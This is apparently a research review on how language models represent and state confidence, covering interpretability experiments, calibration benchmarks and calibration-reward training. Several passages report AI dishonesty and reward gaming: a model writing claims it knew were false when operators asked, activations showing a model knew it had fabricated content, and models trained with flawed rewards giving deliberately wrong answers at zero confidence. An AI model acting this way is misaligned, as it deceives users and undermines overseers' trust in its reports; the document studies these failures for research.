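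The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features in Claude. When they activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from cases where their method worked, and it gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

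The circuit responds to familiarity, even when the model doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For the less famous researcher Josh Batson, the features were inactive and the model declined without any intervention. A model that refuses by default can therefore avoid inventing facts about people it doesn't recognise, but still invent them when it recognises a name and doesn't know the fact.

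### How Gemma arrives at a rating

Kumaran and colleagues used similar interventions to trace how Gemma 3 27B produces a stated confidence. The model has 62 layers. Each layer updates the activations at every token, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to rate the answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", after which the model wrote its rating.

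The researchers wanted to know when the model assesses its answer. If it does so only on request, it should work out the rating at the final colon by looking back at the question and answer. If it assesses the answer earlier and stores the result, a likely place to find that result is the line break, where the model has processed the whole answer but not the request for a rating.

They first tried steering, which means adding a vector to the activations. The vector was the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 answers it had rated most confidently and on 25 it had rated least confidently. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right from wrong. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same procedure worked at the final colon, but mainly at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect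 at the token immediately after the line break.

Steering shows that a change at the line break can alter the rating, but not that the line break normally carries the necessary information. To test this, the researchers ran a patching experiment. They replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which dropped the ratings to the lowest level, and then restored the original activations at one token and one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon at late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from that token.

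The activations at the line break might still encode the content of the answer rather than an assessment of it. To test this, the researchers swapped these activations between questions. When a question that Gemma had rated highly received activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised low ratings. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which shows that the activations carried information about confidence that could affect the rating of a different question.

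Finally, the researchers traced the information's route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. They used a shorter prompt with a 0–9 scale, which left fewer tokens that could carry information indirectly. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, mostly at layers 22 to 28. These results suggest that Gemma gathers information from the answer, stores an assessment at the line break and retrieves it to give a rating.

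In the longer prompt, preventing all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings. Letting only the line break attend to the answer reduced this to 40%, so much of the information evidently travelled by another route. The general pattern also appeared with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the models Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, erasing the information stored at the line break had no effect, probably because the written reasoning contained much of the same information.

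It is less certain how automatic the assessment is. Kumaran and colleagues told the model in the first line of the prompt that it would see an answer it had given before, which could itself encourage some evaluation. They did not test paraphrases of their prompts.

### More than token probability

The stored assessment could simply be a summary of the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting Gemma's ratings from six measures of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the highest. These measures together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

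Intervening on the token from which the model generates the start of its answer also did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, using information partly separate from what produced the answer. Psychologists call this a second-order account of confidence. A system whose confidence came only from the strength of its original choice would have no independent basis for noticing that the choice was wrong.

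But the extra information does not make the rating more accurate. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token probability did. The 38% reflects anything that helps predict the rating, which might include the model's familiarity with the topic or a general tendency to sound sure, as well as evidence that the answer is correct.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

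In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied why stated confidence differs so much from accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem correctly over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution. They trained another to predict the confidence the model would state, using activations from a prompt that told it to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

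A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity compares two directions and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state, and that it is overconfident because its stated confidence doesn't draw on information it already has.

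The low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular weights can even make identical predictions, for example if two activations always rise and fall together and each probe reads a different one.

Miao and Ungar therefore ran stronger tests. They found ten directions in the activations that helped to predict accuracy and ten that helped to predict confidence, and removed each set in turn. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions. So the two kinds of information are largely separate, but they are not independent, because the best-matching combinations from the two sets still had a correlation of up to 0.40.

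Miao and Ungar got different angles by using average activations instead of probe weights. They subtracted the average for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence questions, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63. They attribute the fall to reasoning interfering with self-assessment. However, this prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The fall therefore seems to come from asking for both tasks, not from written reasoning.

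They also controlled stated confidence with a steering vector, which they built by asking the same questions with different instructions. Some instructions told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and others encouraged it to trust itself. On mathematics problems, adding or subtracting this vector moved Llama's average stated confidence from 45% up to 86% or down to 18%. The method compares activations within each question, so by design it leaves out differences between problems the model can and cannot solve. This partly explains why the vector lacks information about accuracy.

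Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how strongly to steer each answer. Calibration error on the mathematics problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The activations therefore contain enough information for much better ratings. The experiment did not test whether the model can read this information unaided, since an external probe chose the target and the steering made the model state it.

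### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies measured confidence at different times. Gemma rated an answer it could see, much as a person judges their confidence in an answer they have remembered. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances of solving a problem before attempting it, so they had no answer to assess and store. Their ratings resemble the feeling of knowing that comes before recall.

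Size alone cannot explain the difference, because Kumaran and colleagues found signs of a stored rating in Qwen 2.5 7B too. But they used the version trained to follow instructions, while Miao and Ungar's published angles come from the version that was only pretrained.

More importantly, the main findings are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues showed where the rating comes from and that token probabilities do not explain most of it, but not that it closely matches the model's best information about accuracy. A model could store a detailed assessment after every answer, retrieve it accurately, and still be overconfident because the assessment mostly reflects something other than accuracy. The disagreement is over whether the stored information is an evaluation of the answer's quality, as Kumaran and colleagues suggest, or is only loosely related to it.

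Later work by the first study's lead author supports the second reading. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models without extended reasoning, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, answered two sets of multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. In a separate step, they saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". On the ten-level scale, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness for every model on both question sets, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher. For calibrated token probabilities, the same difference ranged from −0.06 to +0.14 and was usually close to zero.

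This pattern could arise even if confidence contains nothing but noisy evidence about correctness. If a model withholds answers whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, confidence will predict withholding very well. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was right. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the available evidence about correctness, which seems reasonable here because adding stated confidence to them improved predictions of correctness only slightly.

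Activations recorded just after the model answered already predicted the later choice. In both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the directions associated with that choice and with correctness were roughly perpendicular. This result is close to Miao and Ungar's, but it comes from the larger model and from the stage where Kumaran and colleagues had located the stored rating. On this evidence, stated confidence is better understood as a model's tendency to keep its answer, which is related to correctness but can differ from it considerably.

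Overconfidence may also enter when the model retrieves the rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that two models, each with three billion parameters, had rated highly. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and kept the cases where this lowered the model's confidence. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, raised the rating at the last token of the prompt. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases.

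Steering these components improved calibration on all the questions in a trivia test, not just the selected ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020 at the setting that reduced it most. But, as with Model A, calibration error can be low even when every answer gets the same rating. Slightly weaker steering gave a higher calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The stronger steering removed more of the bias, but also some of the information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

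## How accurate stated confidence is in current models

The experiments on activations used open models, most of them small. Developers of the most capable models seldom let outsiders see activations, so researchers test those models by asking them to state their confidence in each answer and grading the answers. Results on single questions vary widely, even between models that the same company released in the same year.

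### Fifteen models on 200 questions

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, compares 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first author wrote 200 four-option questions by hand, 50 of each of four kinds, and kept them private so that no model could learn the answers in training. The spatial questions describe moving objects, such as a marble in a mug that has a hole in the bottom and is turned upside down. The mathematics questions need several exact steps, and the word-lookup questions require a particular word from a well-known book. The "unknowable" questions concern facts that a model could hardly have come across, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

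Each model went through the whole set three times, choosing an option for each question and giving a confidence from 0 to 100. One human volunteer answered the same questions once, with internet access and a minute for each. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the Brier score that each would have received for stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, as Model A did.

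| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
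| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from calibrated guessing. This is a harsh comparison, because a model that gets between 25% and 75% of its answers right would score worse than 0.1875 even if it always stated its exact average accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only slightly worse than 0.1875, and its confidence was informative, since always stating 67% would have scored 0.220. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as they would have with a constant. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether it was right.

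The two leaders also differ in the last column. Opus 4.6's confidence improved on a constant by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.040, so Opus owed more of its score to its confidence and Gemini owed more to getting answers right. The volunteer's confidence improved on a constant by 0.103, more than any model's. That figure is approximate, because the volunteer's published accuracies on the four kinds of question average 66%, not 70.5%.

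Anthropic's models improved with each release. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points, but calibration error halved from 0.141 to 0.069. Google's Flash-Lite, however, did worse than older Gemini 2.5 models.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually reported about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. The prompt may have encouraged this underconfidence by telling the models that 25 meant a random guess. The questions also make good scores easier to get in one respect, because a model can separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones just by noticing which questions are unknowable.

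The ranking is less certain than it looks from scores given to three decimal places. The error margins that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report reflect how much a model's score varied when it repeated the same questions, and a different set of questions would add variation. For an accuracy of 76% on 200 questions, the standard error is about three percentage points. Refusals complicate the comparison because each one counted as a guess at 25%, and GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, often because it would not reproduce text from a copyrighted book. The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. The OpenAI models all belong to the GPT-5 family, introduced in August 2025, and the newest Anthropic and Google models date from early 2026.

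### Too sure on hard questions, too doubtful on easy ones

A model's average overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models.

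Those sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, predicts the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability for any prediction k and margin r:

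p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. The model can infer from the question how hard the prediction is. Predicting when an 80-year-old man will die to within 20 years is easy, while predicting when a newborn will die to within one year is nearly impossible.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose only 56% as much as the true probability. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It needs no special psychological cause, because any confidence signal that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.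 Subtracting nine points from every rating would not correct these models, because it would make their underconfidence on easy questions worse.

All the models except Llama 3.1 8B made almost equally good predictions on LifeEval, which makes their confidence easy to compare. Their predictions had an average chance of being right of between 53.0% and 54.5%, and the best possible predictions would have had 56.8%. Average confidence ranged from 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.8% for Claude Haiku 3. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions got harder. A slope of 1 means that a model's confidence does not change with difficulty. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.092 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

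LifeEval is limited as a test of self-knowledge because it requires knowledge of how widely ages at death vary, which is a fact about people, not about the model. A model could score perfectly on LifeEval and still be unable to tell which dates and names it recalls correctly.

Another of the six sets comes closer to testing that ability. Michael and colleagues showed the models 2,000 ready-made answers, half of them fabricated, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models were overconfident here too, giving the false answers too much credit. The results on the law school puzzles are less secure because the analysis kept only the 86 of 230 questions that every model answered in the required format.

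### Wrong answers and abstentions in newer models

For models released in the second half of 2026, much of the available evidence comes from tests that penalise wrong answers instead of asking for a probability. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions covering 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, and declining to answer does not change it. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

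When the AA-Omniscience test first appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the benchmarking company that runs it. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists net scores of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

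The models behave very differently in ways these totals don't show. The published scores and rates imply roughly the following results per 100 questions, with small rounding errors.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or only partly answered | 37 | 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong | 7% | 24% |
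| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions than Carbon, getting about nine more right and 17 more wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. Fable would be more useful to someone who checks every answer.

Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate in the last row by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model failed to get right, whether it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined. Fable's 69% means that when it failed to get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of answering in part or declining. It doesn't mean that most of Fable's answers are false.

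A low rate can also be misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised test, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about half the questions correctly and must have declined or only partly answered most of the rest. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Caution can still be an improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's 23-point gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the company's overall index to fewer hallucinations and better performance on agent tasks.

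Without Fable's confidence in each answer, these figures cannot show whether it overrates its doubtful answers or rates them accurately and gives them anyway.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports results on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The extra right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. This would happen if Mythos 5.1 had become willing to give answers with about an even chance of being right, with no change in how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

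The 0.57 corresponds to 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, well above the 46 that Artificial Analysis reported for Fable 5.1. The use of public questions probably doesn't explain the gap, since Artificial Analysis found that scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. But the setups also differed, because Anthropic tested Mythos, while Fable's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. Comparisons are more reliable between models that one organisation tested in the same way.

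A model may also assert something it does not believe. Anthropic tested this with MASK, a set of prompts that first establish what a model believes and then pressure it to say otherwise. Over 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. When operator instructions called for it, the model would write, for instance, that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false but judged the request to be low in harm. In such cases, a confident statement reveals little about the model's own assessment.

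Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Its tests, in which experts used the model on biological research problems, found a kind of miscalibration that factual questions do not measure. The system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the model as highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered. Nobody can grade such judgments with an answer key, so a model could do well on AA-Omniscience and still make them badly.

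### Whether more reasoning helps

Evidence on whether reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate is mixed, partly because the studies change different things. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 76.6%, so most of the gain from low to standard effort came from better confidence ratings rather than more correct answers. The difference between standard and high effort was smaller than the variation between runs.

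Michael and colleagues found a larger difference between reasoning models and other models. On LifeEval, the average calibration error was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six others. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models also gave more varied ratings; 61% were multiples of five, compared with 91% for the others.

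Much of this gap could come from differences in model size and age, because the comparison group included Claude Haiku 3 and two versions of Llama 3.1. A fairer comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, since DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Their predictions were about equally good, but R1, the reasoning model, had a calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3. R1's advantage may come from what it learned in training rather than from writing out its reasoning, since the LifeEval prompt told all the models to work step by step. Working through mortality statistics also helps on LifeEval, and reasoning may help with that more than with judging a half-remembered fact.

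Tests of recall suggest a smaller benefit from more reasoning. On the earlier AA-Omniscience leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 66% to 67% between its two highest settings. A model that never learned the year a museum opened cannot work it out by reasoning, though it might use the time to notice that it is unsure.

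Reasoning can also make token probabilities an unreliable signal for outsiders judging a model's confidence. Michael and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with the probability of the token that gives the final answer. They found that once a model has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" becomes very likely whether or not the reasoning was sound, so its probability mostly measures agreement with the preceding text. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than these token probabilities.

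The clearest evidence against training models to reason comes from questions they should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most directly. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction made models decline more often but did not solve the problem.

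These findings are compatible with the improvement on ConfidenceBench, where every question had a right answer among four options and a model that had to guess could report 25% confidence. AbstentionBench required the model to detect a problem with the question and decline to answer. A model that has learned to keep working until it reaches an answer may become better at rating its confidence in its answers but worse at declining to answer.

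### Confidence expressed in words

Most users never ask for a numerical confidence level. They judge how far to rely on an answer from its wording, such as "the museum opened in 1962" or "it probably opened in 1962". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, the source of the faithfulness score, compared the wording of models' answers to factual questions with how consistent those answers were across repeated samples. Models mostly answered without hedging, even when the samples disagreed. When instructed to express uncertainty, they hedged more, but often on answers that were consistent across samples.

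*MetaFaith* (2025), by Liu, Yona and colleagues, extended the comparison to a wider range of models, datasets and prompts, with similar results. Ordinary prompts for expressing uncertainty helped only slightly, and some methods that bring confidence closer to accuracy made the wording less faithful. Prompts modelled on human metacognition raised faithfulness by up to 61%. Such a gain from a prompt alone suggests that part of the failure comes from how models habitually write rather than from a lack of information about their own uncertainty.

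Anthropic found a related failure when it examined Mythos 5.1's activations with a tool that translates them into ordinary language. In some transcripts, the activations indicated that the model considered a caveat important, but its reply omitted it. In others, they indicated that the model knew it had made something up. These examples cannot show how common the failure is, because they came from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. The translations are also only an interpretation of the activations.

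People also misjudge how accurate a model's answers are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

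## Training models to report their uncertainty

Much of this overconfidence comes from how developers score answers during training and testing. Changing the scoring method can make a model's stated confidence far more accurate. However, some changes teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose, and the improvement can shrink on unfamiliar questions.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

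Pretraining tends to leave a model's probabilities well calibrated, because any systematic gap between its predictions and the text raises the training loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

A calibrated model can still invent facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised set of such facts, that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases. OpenAI's article about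 the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

The usual scoring discourages models from answering "I don't know", because that earns the same zero as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The same rule is standard in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, where a program checks each final answer and rewards only correct ones.

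A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for an answer is positive only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. On average, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

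Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in the prompt. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking higher accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every error penalty tested, including zero, for which the researchers told the model to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

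The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher. But without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Knowing the threshold doesn't help a model much if it overestimates its chance of being right.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Rewarding abstention teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. To teach it to estimate the chance itself, the reward has to depend on the number it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives:

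reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best report is the true probability. The expected reward for an honest report is p², which rises with p, so the model still gains by finding better answers. For example, the expected reward is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.64 for one with an 80% chance. If the model states 100% confidence in the 50% answer, its expected reward falls from 0.25 to 0.

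The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get the highest possible reward, 0, every time by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

A correctness term does not make every penalty safe. Under a logarithmic penalty, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). This penalty is also a proper scoring rule, so the best report for any given answer is still q = p. The expected reward for an honest report is:

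p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns ln 1 = 0, so the model scores higher on average by giving that answer instead of its best guess. The same is true whenever the best guess has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues compared the logarithmic and Brier penalties in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. A model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier penalty, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. The collapse did not occur on ordinary reading questions, where accuracy was 59.5%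 with the logarithmic penalty and 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

### Which rewards a model can game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage a model to report its confidence honestly and give its best available answer. Their result connects calibration rewards to the penalty t/(1 − t). The model can be thought of as facing a separate bet at every threshold t. It wins 1 if its answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Stating a confidence of q means accepting all the bets with thresholds below q and declining the others, so a model that reports its confidence honestly accepts exactly the bets that are worth taking.

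The bets can have different weights. If each has a weight of 2(1 − t), the totals for right and wrong answers are:

right: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are the same amounts as in Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that every reward satisfying their basic conditions is a weighted sum of such bets, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The fixed amount for a right answer must be at least as large as the one for a wrong answer, so at a confidence near zero, a right answer must not earn less than a wrong one. The reward with a single Brier penalty just meets this condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. The reward with a doubled Brier penalty fails, because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1. The logarithmic reward also fails, because ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero.

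The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards on reading and mathematics questions. For the reading questions, they removed two of the supplied sources, which made a question harder if those sources were relevant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Reading, easy | Reading, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
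| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The doubled penalty makes deliberate errors worthwhile when the chance of being right is below 50%. As predicted, it did more damage on hard reading questions, where accuracy fell by more than half, than on easy ones. In mathematics, it eliminated right answers on one set of problems but barely affected the other, which shows that a flawed reward does not always cause visible harm.

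A theoretically sound reward does not guarantee good results. One reward that passed the theoretical test, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic penalties, reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. The theory shows which behaviour maximizes the reward, but training may produce a worse one.

Rewards that pass the test also differ in how heavily they penalise confidence that is too high or too low. Tan, Lin and colleagues ranked these rewards by the size of this penalty and found that the choice of reward affected the trained models in the expected direction. Models trained with the correctness-only reward, which doesn't penalise misstated confidence, were the most overconfident.

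### What calibration rewards achieve

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that required information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They tested it on complete questions of the same kind and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares the original model with versions trained with ordinary rewards and with calibration rewards.

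| | Original model | Ordinary rewards | Calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy, six other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Brier score | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

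Ordinary training produced a model that assigned near-certain confidence to every answer. Its calibration error on the first test, 0.37, equals its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. Calibration error on this test fell during ordinary training only because accuracy rose. On the six other sets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error increased.

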